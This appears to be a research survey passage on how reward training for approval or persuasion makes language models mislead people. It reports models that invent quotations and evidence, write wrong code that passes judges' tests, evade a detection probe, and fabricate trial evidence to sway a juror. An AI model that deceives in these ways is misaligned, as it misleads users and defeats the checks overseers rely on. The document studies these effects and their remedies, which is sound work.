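People then judged outputs from before and after RL without knowing which was which. The 35 readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per question. The 10 programmers were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts and had already dropped candidates who were careless or agreed with everything. Judges stated their confidence that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance.

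| Setting | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more accurate in any setting. With the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more than half the time. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 per setting, so harder questions cannot explain the increase.

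A few gullible judges cannot explain the increase in errors either, because error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading settings and for 90% of the programmers. With only ten programmers, the last result is just within the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). The judges also did not try less hard. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

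### What the models learned to do

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RL, but it did so more skillfully after. Before RL, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsense or supported the other answer. After RL, when asked about funding for open-access journals, the model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The model also picked out real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer, so a judge could not catch the problem just by checking that the quotations were in the passage. It also contradicted itself less after RL, whereas one earlier argument began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

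Before RL, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote. After RL, its wrong programs could pass all three to five of a judge's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one case, the judge caught a wrong pre-RL program that passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but missed a post-RL program that passed only 26.8%.

The later programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated loops and conditions, so judges relied more on running tests. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges tend to look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

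Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Such probes had worked almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the probe did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. A detector that works on deliberate sabotage may therefore miss errors that training has unintentionally made more convincing.

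### Training on the true answers instead

As a control, the team trained the same kinds of model on the gold labels, rewarding the reading model only for a correct answer and the programming model only for passing every test. People judged 160 of the original 250 questions in each task.

Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than under the approval-based rewards. This training didn't reward the reading model for explaining itself well, so its arguments were often unconvincing and many judges chose "unsure". The programmers' confidence became a better predictor of whether a program worked.

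RL alone therefore does not make wrong answers this convincing; the reward also matters. But the control compares a perfect reward with three particular imperfect ones, so it cannot show whether a reward that imitated human approval more accurately would have made wrong answers just as convincing.

### A dispute over missing text

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that both reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story. The models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

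The policy lacked most of the story too. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and rated 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a policy can do little to raise its reward except argue better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

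They then fixed the general-reward setting by giving both the policy and the reward model the full story, having the policy reason before answering, and replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. This time accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy no longer fell, and it stayed close to chance.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considers the missing text part of the design, because people in a hurry cannot check a long source either. This is a reasonable defence of the reward models but a weaker one of the policy, since an assistant asked about a document has usually been given it.

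The repaired experiment undermines the finding that RLHF taught the reading model nothing useful, but it doesn't show that the model's remaining mistakes were harmless. At 72% accuracy, more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong, and no human judges took part, so nobody knows whether the wrong answers had become more convincing. Accuracy and the false positive rate can rise together. Chandna and colleagues had the computing budget to repair only one of the three settings. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and write that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings.

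The programming result has held up better. Its reward came from running real tests, so it did not depend on a judge that lacked the text. But the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit may have led the policy to write dense programs, which would explain some of the loss of readability.

### Misleading a customer when the facts are available

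If the reading model misled people only because it didn't know the answers, giving a model the facts should remove the problem. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant that could see a table of three products with their features and prices, which the customer could not see. After each conversation, a simulated customer (Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters) decided what to buy and rated the service.

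The researchers also scored the purchase itself. Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close it was to the cheapest suitable one. When a 7-billion-parameter assistant was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily, but the average purchase score fell below zero, so customers would on average have done better buying nothing. In one example, the assistant said that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

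But when the simulated customers learned how their purchase had turned out before rating the assistant, purchase scores and satisfaction rose together. Liang and colleagues report that real people also made better purchases, and were more satisfied, with the assistants trained on this delayed feedback. So without delayed feedback, a policy that could have told the truth learned not to, because the judge couldn't check its claims. However, the judge in training was simulated, and a person might have been more suspicious of a sales pitch.

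*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of responses received the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. In a shopping benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading someone with literally true statements. These results measure wording, not how many people believed something false as a result.

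### Time limits, small models and simple tests

A passage of 5,000 tokens is around 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read. Readers with three minutes could only skim it, and they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RL. More time would surely have helped, since the gold labels came from people with no time limit. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They point out that real chatbot ratings are often hastier, with untrained users spending perhaps a minute on each.

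The models tested were small and are now old. In the check by Chandna and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 92% to 95% of the reading questions correctly when given the full stories, so Zhou's limit on undeserved approval would be at most 8 percentage points. A fair test of a current model would need questions that it often gets wrong and that people cannot check quickly. The outcome of such a test cannot be predicted from the results for 7-billion-parameter models, because a stronger model might make fewer mistakes but defend them better.

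The programming result is less surprising because the reward used only two tests, and a policy trained to pass simple tests can be expected to pass simple tests. A developer who had all 34 tests would use them, but many developers have only the tests that someone thought to write. If the reward and the final human check both rely on obvious cases, passing the human check is poor evidence that a program works.

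### When an adviser is consistently wrong

Two studies from 2026 examine how people respond to newer models. Neither trained a model on anyone's approval, so they measure the effect of exposure to persuasion, not the effect of optimization. They are still relevant to how well people can serve as judges.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer. Depending on the condition, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

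The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in that fifth conversation. The adviser was right about half the time in the first two rows and always wrong in the last two.

| Participant's view of the fifth question | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
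| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Participants learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they found out the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row did as well as one that had been right four times. (The difference in the last row is not statistically significant.) Judges who supply approval for training usually don't find out the correct answers either.

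Even with feedback, some participants followed an adviser they considered unreliable. In the first experiment, participants rated the consistently wrong adviser's reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still adopted its final answer. They were also unsure whether it had made honest mistakes or was following instructions to mislead them.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. By the end, participants agreed with the model in 83% of conversations and with the humans in 65%. GPT-5 never gave up its assigned position in any of its 702 conversations. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a false answer. Across the pooled experiments, the models were clearly more persuasive for true answers than for false ones only when participants started out confident.

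### Expertise and willingness to think

Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject more highly answered its questions more accurately when they worked alone, but they were no better at resisting the adviser. This is weak evidence about specialists, because only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced" and most participants in the first three experiments were psychology undergraduates. Wen and colleagues' programmers were more experienced, and they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after RL.

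People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues measured the trait with a questionnaire in the first three experiments and found that people one standard deviation higher on the scale were about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. The effect is small compared with that of feedback, and it comes from an exploratory analysis. After correction for the number of traits tested, it held clearly for changes in confidence but only marginally for changes of answer.

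Giving people more time may not help much if they don't use it. Participants could talk to the adviser for up to five minutes, but in the first experiment the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes. They earned nothing for being right, so judges with more at stake might take longer and resist persuasion better.

### Four weeks of good advice

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) studied people whose adviser was nearly always right. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 participants judged whether news headlines and their images were real or fake. They discussed each item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. The researchers had removed the items the chatbot misclassified.

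Accuracy rose an average of 21 percentage points with the chatbot's help. Participants whose first answer was wrong changed it in 81% of conversations. But when participants judged new items alone right afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The decline came entirely from fake items, which they increasingly judged to be real.

This is not good evidence that the chatbot did lasting damage to anyone's judgement. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot explains part of the larger drop. The study also had no comparison group that went without the chatbot. The safer reading is that a month of accurate, persuasive help did not teach people to spot fakes by themselves.

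The chatbot's style of help may have affected how well participants detected fakes on their own. In an exploratory analysis, they tended to detect more when it had asked them guiding questions and fewer when it had given away the answer at the start. These are correlations, and the chatbot may instead have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

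## What makes models more persuasive, and what does it cost in accuracy?

The chatbot in Rani and colleagues' study argued only for correct answers. A political campaign or a seller, by contrast, chooses the conclusion first and wants a model that moves people towards it. Researchers who study this kind of persuasion measure how far a conversation changes someone's attitude. Most political opinions have no established correct answer, so the researchers cannot say whether people ended up right or wrong, but they can check the model's factual claims.

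The largest experiments of this kind come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models, some of which had extra training for persuasion. The conversations covered 707 political positions. Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

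By this measure, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message from the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

### How much each lever adds

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the effects of model size, post-training (any training after the initial pre-training on text), prompting and personalization.

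| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more pre-training compute | +1.59 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | 8.6 |
| Reward model picks the replies, open models | +2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model picks the replies, commercial models | +0.63 | 9.8 |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | +2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personalization | +0.43 | 8.5 |

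The estimate for compute comes from 17 base models. To isolate the effect of size, the group gave open models of many sizes the same conversational training. In these models, ten times more compute raised persuasion by 1.83 points. Size had no reliable effect among models that companies had trained with their own methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are both probably much larger. It also beat the older GPT-4o by more than the group's curve predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. The companies don't publish their training methods, so outsiders can't tell which change made the newer version more persuasive.

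Personalization added no more than one point to persuasiveness in any version tested, which is surprisingly little given how much people worry about it. Researchers tried telling the model a participant's initial rating and reasons, and also trained models on data that included participants' age, gender and politics.

### Best-of-n on predicted persuasion

The reward model in the table is a GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned on actual attitude changes from 56,283 earlier conversations. It predicts, from the conversation so far, how far the participant's attitude will move. They used it for best-of-n sampling. At each turn, the arguing model wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and the participant saw only the one with the highest prediction.

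Choosing one of 12 replies moves the output by a KL divergence of at most 1.6, by the bound given earlier. These shifts add up when a choice is made at every turn, so seven turns can move the output by up to about 11, slightly further than Gao and colleagues' best-of-60,000 selection of single answers.

This method raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone who can run a small open model and has suitable data could do the same. Commercial models gained less, and the group suggests that these models' candidate replies may have been too similar for the reward model to find a much better one. That explanation fits the simple model of selection above, in which the expected gain is the spread of the scores times m(n). Halving the spread halves the gain, while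 going from 12 candidates to 20 raises it by only about 15%.

The group also fine-tuned open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but the gain of 0.26 points was not statistically significant. Imitation teaches a model what successful conversations look like on average, while the reward model could compare several replies to the same person at the same point in a conversation. The reward model may be capable of more, since in these experiments it never chose between replies written under different prompts.

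### More claims, and less accurate ones

Each model received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as possible, and others specified a strategy, such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. Prompting for facts and evidence was the most effective, while prompting for moral appeals was less effective than the basic prompt.

Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could check, a measure they call information density. Prompts that produced more of these claims were more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.77, though the interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99). Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of added persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

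Extra claims explain only part of the reward model's effect. It raised the number of claims in open models' conversations by only 1.15, which at 0.3 points per claim would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added, so it must also have been selecting for something else.

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and the group counted scores above 50 as accurate. On a sample, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims passed, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually lowered that share:

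| Change | Effect on persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts-and-evidence prompt, GPT-4o (March 2025) | Higher | 78% → 62% |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt, GPT-4.5, second experiment | Higher | 70% → 56% |
| Facts-and-evidence prompt, GPT-4.5, third experiment | Higher | 82% → 72% |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 points | Down 12.5 points |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 points | Down 2.2 points |
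| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | No clear change | Up 4.9 points |

Model size was an exception. Among the open models with identical training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A model can therefore become more persuasive without becoming less accurate, and the effect on accuracy seems to depend on how a developer increases persuasiveness. The reward model was the only change in the table that optimized directly for persuasion, and it reduced accuracy the least.

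Finally, the group estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalization could produce an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In these conditions the models made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average condition. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

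### Do the false claims do the persuading?

Inaccurate claims might persuade people better than accurate ones, perhaps because the model can invent exactly the statistic it needs. Optimizing for persuasion would then directly reward invention. Alternatively, a model might make more errors when it has to produce many claims quickly. A developer could then remove the errors without losing much persuasiveness.

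Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. After they accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told a large Llama model to use made-up information. Its persuasive effect did not increase, and if anything fell slightly, but the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a change to test the idea properly.

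The two explanations are hard to separate in the case of the March 2025 GPT-4o. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Given the accuracy rates above, that is at least 15 accurate claims and 9 inaccurate ones, compared with at most 8 accurate and about 2 inaccurate under other prompts. Both numbers rose, so either increase could have produced the extra persuasion.

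*Just the Facts* (2026) tested the role of facts more directly, using a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories people believed. When the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, its effect was much weaker than in every other condition. When it gave relevant facts with no instruction to persuade, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as with the ordinary persuasive chatbot. Asking for short replies roughly halved the length of the conversations and cut the number of claims by about a third, without a comparable loss of effect. So including some evidence seems to matter more than including as much as possible.

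But in that experiment, the chatbot was arguing for the side with plenty of real evidence. A model with a weak case may run out of accurate claims and have to either say less or make something up.

### Newer models

Later experiments also found a link between persuasion and the amount of information, but not for every model. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had picked the issues and been paid to research them.

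The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' effect fell by 4.2 points and they only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The researchers assigned this limit at random, so the result is better evidence than a correlation. But the limit changed the length, speed and content of the replies together, so the number of claims may be only part of the explanation.

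*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same facts-and-evidence prompt with seven models and 19,145 people. Overall, that prompt was no more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. In the second of two experiments, GPT-5 raised the share of people who took its side by 20 percentage points with the plain prompt but by only 11 with the facts-and-evidence prompt. In the first experiment, the facts-and-evidence prompt also made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, though the drop was smaller. The prompt seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive, but those gains were small compared with their margins of error.

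Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate the tactics used in 4,790 conversations. Heavy use of sources and numbers was not associated with attitude change. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, was most strongly associated with it, and GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt. But a model might suggest a petition only after someone has started to agree, so the tactic could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause. The safest conclusion is that using many facts persuaded people well for many models up to early 2025, but that this doesn't hold for every later model.

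Warning the audience is a possible defence, but the evidence conflicts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuaded people less when they knew it was meant to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, a similar warning made no detectable difference. A listener who distrusts the chatbot may still find its evidence convincing.

### Training a prosecutor to convince a simulated juror

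Most of the models tested in the political experiments had not been trained with RL to change a listener's mind. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model this way in a setting where made-up claims are easier to identify, using records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, a London court, from 1674 to 1913. The trained model plays a prosecutor who may use only a fixed list of evidence. The juror is a frozen language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which gives its probability of convicting after each of three rounds.

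The reward is

μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f,

where μ₀ is the juror's probability of convicting at the start, μ₃ is the probability after the third round, and f is a score for correct formatting. The formula includes neither the evidence list nor whether the defendant was actually guilty.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. Against a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, the smaller model's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 and the larger model's from 0.37 to 0.86. The largest possible shift was 0.90, so both models ended near the maximum.

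Both models also learned to invent evidence. They made about one fabricated claim per case before training and more than six after it. Nearly every transcript from training against the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% when the juror started undecided. Making the judge harder to convince therefore gave no protection here, and may have made things worse because the models had more reward to gain.

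Wei and colleagues also checked for 11 tactics that they consider misaligned, including misrepresenting real evidence, making threats and pressing the juror to change its belief. The number of different tactics of this kind per case rose by more than a quarter. The models fabricated more in two conversations they had not trained on, one about selling a house and one about giving nutrition advice.

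The researchers analysed 8,800 conversations to find out which tactics the reward favoured, adjusting for the prompt and the strength of each case. The tactics most strongly associated with a large shift in the juror's belief included false information, misrepresentation and pressure, but also some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. The reward gave the policy no incentive to use the legitimate tactics over the others.

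In the political conversations, inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than claims in general. The two results may be compatible, because a model talking about politics can draw on many real facts, while a prosecutor with a short list of evidence can add new facts only by inventing them. The juror was also a language model, and people might have been more or less sceptical.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was both the juror and the auditor, so invented claims it could identify when asked to look for them still helped convince it as a juror. The audit measured whether the evidence supported the claims, but the experiment didn't measure whether the juror's verdicts became less accurate, because the prosecutor always argued for conviction.

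### Deception or hallucination?

Wei and colleagues call it deception when a policy knowingly invents evidence, and hallucination when it does so without noticing. They took 100 fabricated claims from each model at steps 0, 50 and 100 of training and asked the model at each step whether the claims were true. They asked once outside the role-play and once mid-trial, with instructions to answer truthfully for the court record.

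In their example, a man is accused of a murder in 1804, after weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith. The model assesses the claim that nobody reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing. If it rejects the claim, it can recognize that the evidence does not support it. A model that accepts the claim has probably been misled by its own argument too.

Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize, which suggests that the models were inventing cruder claims. But when the researchers tested models on the same set of claims, those from later in training recognized fewer fabrications. All the models also made more mistakes in the prosecutor's role than outside it. Training for persuasion thus seems to have made the models invent more and weakened their ability to tell evidence from invention.

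This test can't fully separate the two explanations. A model that rejects a claim when asked about it may not have assessed whether the claim was true when writing it. The difference still matters in practice, because asking a model whether its statements are true can only catch the made-up claims it can identify as false.

### What reduces fabrication, and what it costs

Wei and colleagues tried three kinds of remedy, the first of which was guidance. They described the acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the prompt, and in some versions also fine-tuned the model on clean examples before RL. This helped at the start. Clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, cut the smaller model's misaligned tactics by 45%. But much of the benefit disappeared during RL. In some cases the model correctly listed a tactic as forbidden in its written reasoning, then used it in its argument anyway.

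Training the models to detect fabrications also failed to solve the problem. They became almost perfect at identifying fabricated claims when asked, but used misaligned tactics about as often as before. Better detection gives a model no incentive to leave out false claims if the reward for convincing the juror stays the same.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned tactic that the auditor found. The largest possible shift was 0.90, so three such tactics cancelled everything the prosecutor could gain. After 200 steps, the models used these tactics less than half as often as before training. Combining the penalty with guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's examples worked best and cut misaligned tactics by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one. Pressure on the juror fell more than false or distorted evidence did.

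The combined remedy reduced the gain in persuasiveness. The shift in the juror's belief grew by 31% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger one, compared with about 76% and 132% under the original reward. Wei and colleagues plot this trade-off as a Pareto frontier, the set of results where a model cannot become more persuasive without using more misaligned tactics. The combined remedy put these small models at about the same level as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

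However, the same auditor supplied the penalty and measured the improvement, so a policy that learned to hide its tactics from the auditor would look as good as one that stopped using them.

Stronger training methods could make a reward without such a penalty more dangerous. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, rewarded a persuader at every turn instead of only at the end. The listener was a Qwen3-14B model that role-played people with different reasons for resisting advice about health, money, work, education or relationships. After each turn, a hidden copy of the conversation put three yes-or-no questions to the listener, such as whether it had become more open to the proposal. If B is the average of its probability of "yes" minus its probability of "no", the reward for turn t is

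(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2.

The full reward also included the listener's final decision and a strategy score from another model. The trained 4-billion-parameter model gained full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version without the turn-by-turn reward and 25.8% for the best untrained model. No part of the reward measured truth, and the experiments used no human listeners.

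### Competing for customers, voters and clicks

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different people, who chose between two messages. In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate whichever message most of them preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the reasons they gave.

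GPT-4o then compared each message with its source, such as a product description or a news article, to look for false or misleading content. These are the results for text feedback, where an untrained model would win 50% of comparisons with itself:

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Problem measured | Share of messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
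| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasize the relative increases, which sound more alarming than the absolute ones. They report a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but among 1,024 test products this amounts to about three more misleading pitches. The clearest increase is in Qwen's social media posts, where the share with disinformation almost tripled. Llama's posts became more accurate and also won more often, so competing for approval didn't always reduce honesty.

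Some of the errors were small. In one post, the trained model changed the number of deaths in a bombing from at least 78 to 80. This didn't obviously make the post more engaging, and it might just be a mistake that training made more common.

El and Zou also tested one of their models on people. Participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after text-feedback training, and chose the trained version 520 times out of 925 (56.2%). This is almost the same as its win rate with simulated customers, which suggests that, at least in sales, what a model learns from a simulated audience can work on a real one. The test measured which product people would rather buy, not whether the descriptions gave them false beliefs about it.

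### Successive training stages, tested on people

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested arguments only on people. The 835 participants, recruited in the US, read texts on ten issues, including Puerto Rican statehood and whether to keep the penny in circulation. One group read neutral texts, and the others read personalized arguments from GPT-4 or from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at one of three training stages.

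The first stage trained Llama on conspiracy websites because it had previously refused to write persuasive texts. The second trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and the third used a variant of DPO to make it favour the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim.

| Text | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama after imitating persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
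| Llama after preference training | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Dalmiere's team found that imitation helped and preference training added almost nothing, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that imitation did little and selection by a reward model helped. Differences in the training data may explain the conflicting results. Dalmiere's team built its preference pairs from the same arguments the model had already learned to imitate, so preference training added little new information. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model learned from tens of thousands of conversations and could respond to each participant.

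GPT-4's personalized arguments changed attitudes no more than neutral text did. This result is harder to explain, because a short message from GPT-4o had a clear effect in the UK experiments. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study, and the effect of each text depended on readers' initial views. They measured attitudes but not the accuracy of the arguments, so it's unclear from the study whether the extra persuasion came with more errors.

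### Rewarding a model for leaving people better informed

A developer can also include the listener's accuracy in the reward. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures belief misalignment, which is how much further from the truth a conversation leaves the listener. In one task, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house with five known features. If the house has no garage and the conversation raises the buyer's estimate of the chance that it has one from 50% to 90%, the buyer's error on that feature grows by 0.4. The measure adds up these changes across all five features and divides by the number of messages from the seller. It falls when the seller persuades the buyer with accurate information, but a true statement can still raise it if the statement is misleading.

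The buyer was a language model, but the measure agreed fairly well with people's judgments of deception. When 20 people rated 60 conversations, the measure's correlation with their ratings was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

Ordinary instruction training did not reliably reduce deception. In the nutrition task, where a model encourages someone to live more healthily, it lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's deception score from 0.44 to 0.13, but in the house task it raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score from 0.20 to 0.67. Abdulhai and colleagues then penalized belief misalignment in RL on whole conversations. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.11 in the house task, 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-trained version, which scored 0.49.

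It also scored lower on task success, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. A version trained only for task success scored 0.40 too, so the drop may have come from the RL itself rather than from greater honesty. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations kept the task score at 0.52 and lowered belief misalignment to 0.25. These scores varied widely between conversations, so the smaller differences may not be real.

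The reward works only when the developer knows the facts and can estimate what the listener believes. That is realistic for the features of a house or the specifications of a product. When the developer doesn't know the answer to a question, they have nothing to compare the listener's beliefs with, so the reward has to depend on someone's judgement again.

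## Do more persuasive debaters make a judge more or less accurate?

In most of the persuasion experiments, the listener heard only one side. In a debate, the judge also hears an opposing case. To test how persuasiveness affects accuracy in this setting, researchers can assign one model the correct answer and a copy of the same model a wrong one, make both more persuasive, and measure how the judge's accuracy changes. Khan and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that accuracy rose. Much of the later work on the question responds to their result.

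### A tournament of 20 debaters

Khan and colleagues needed debaters that ranged from weak to strong. They started with four language models, including GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and made stronger versions in two ways. In best-of-n, the debater wrote up to 32 drafts of an argument, and a preference model chose one. The preference model was GPT-4-Turbo without access to the story, so it closely resembled the judge. In critique-and-refinement, a model wrote several criticisms of a draft, the preference model chose the most helpful one, and the debater revised the draft. Best-of-n produced more persuasive debaters for the same number of model calls.

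The 20 debaters each played four matches on 291 reading questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters earned higher Elo ratings when defending correct answers than when defending wrong ones, and this gap was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The judge chose the right answer more often when the debater had a higher rating.

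Consultants showed the opposite pattern. As n increased, those arguing for wrong answers gained more than those arguing for right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that commercial models already argue well for correct answers because of their earlier training, so optimization has more room to improve their deceptive arguments.

These are the results for GPT-4-Turbo experts with best-of-16 selection:

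| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% or more |

The model judge was as capable as the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between the accuracy of guessing and the accuracy of a judge who could read the story. By the Elo formula, the judge's 76% accuracy means that arguing for the correct answer gave a debater an advantage of about 200 rating points.

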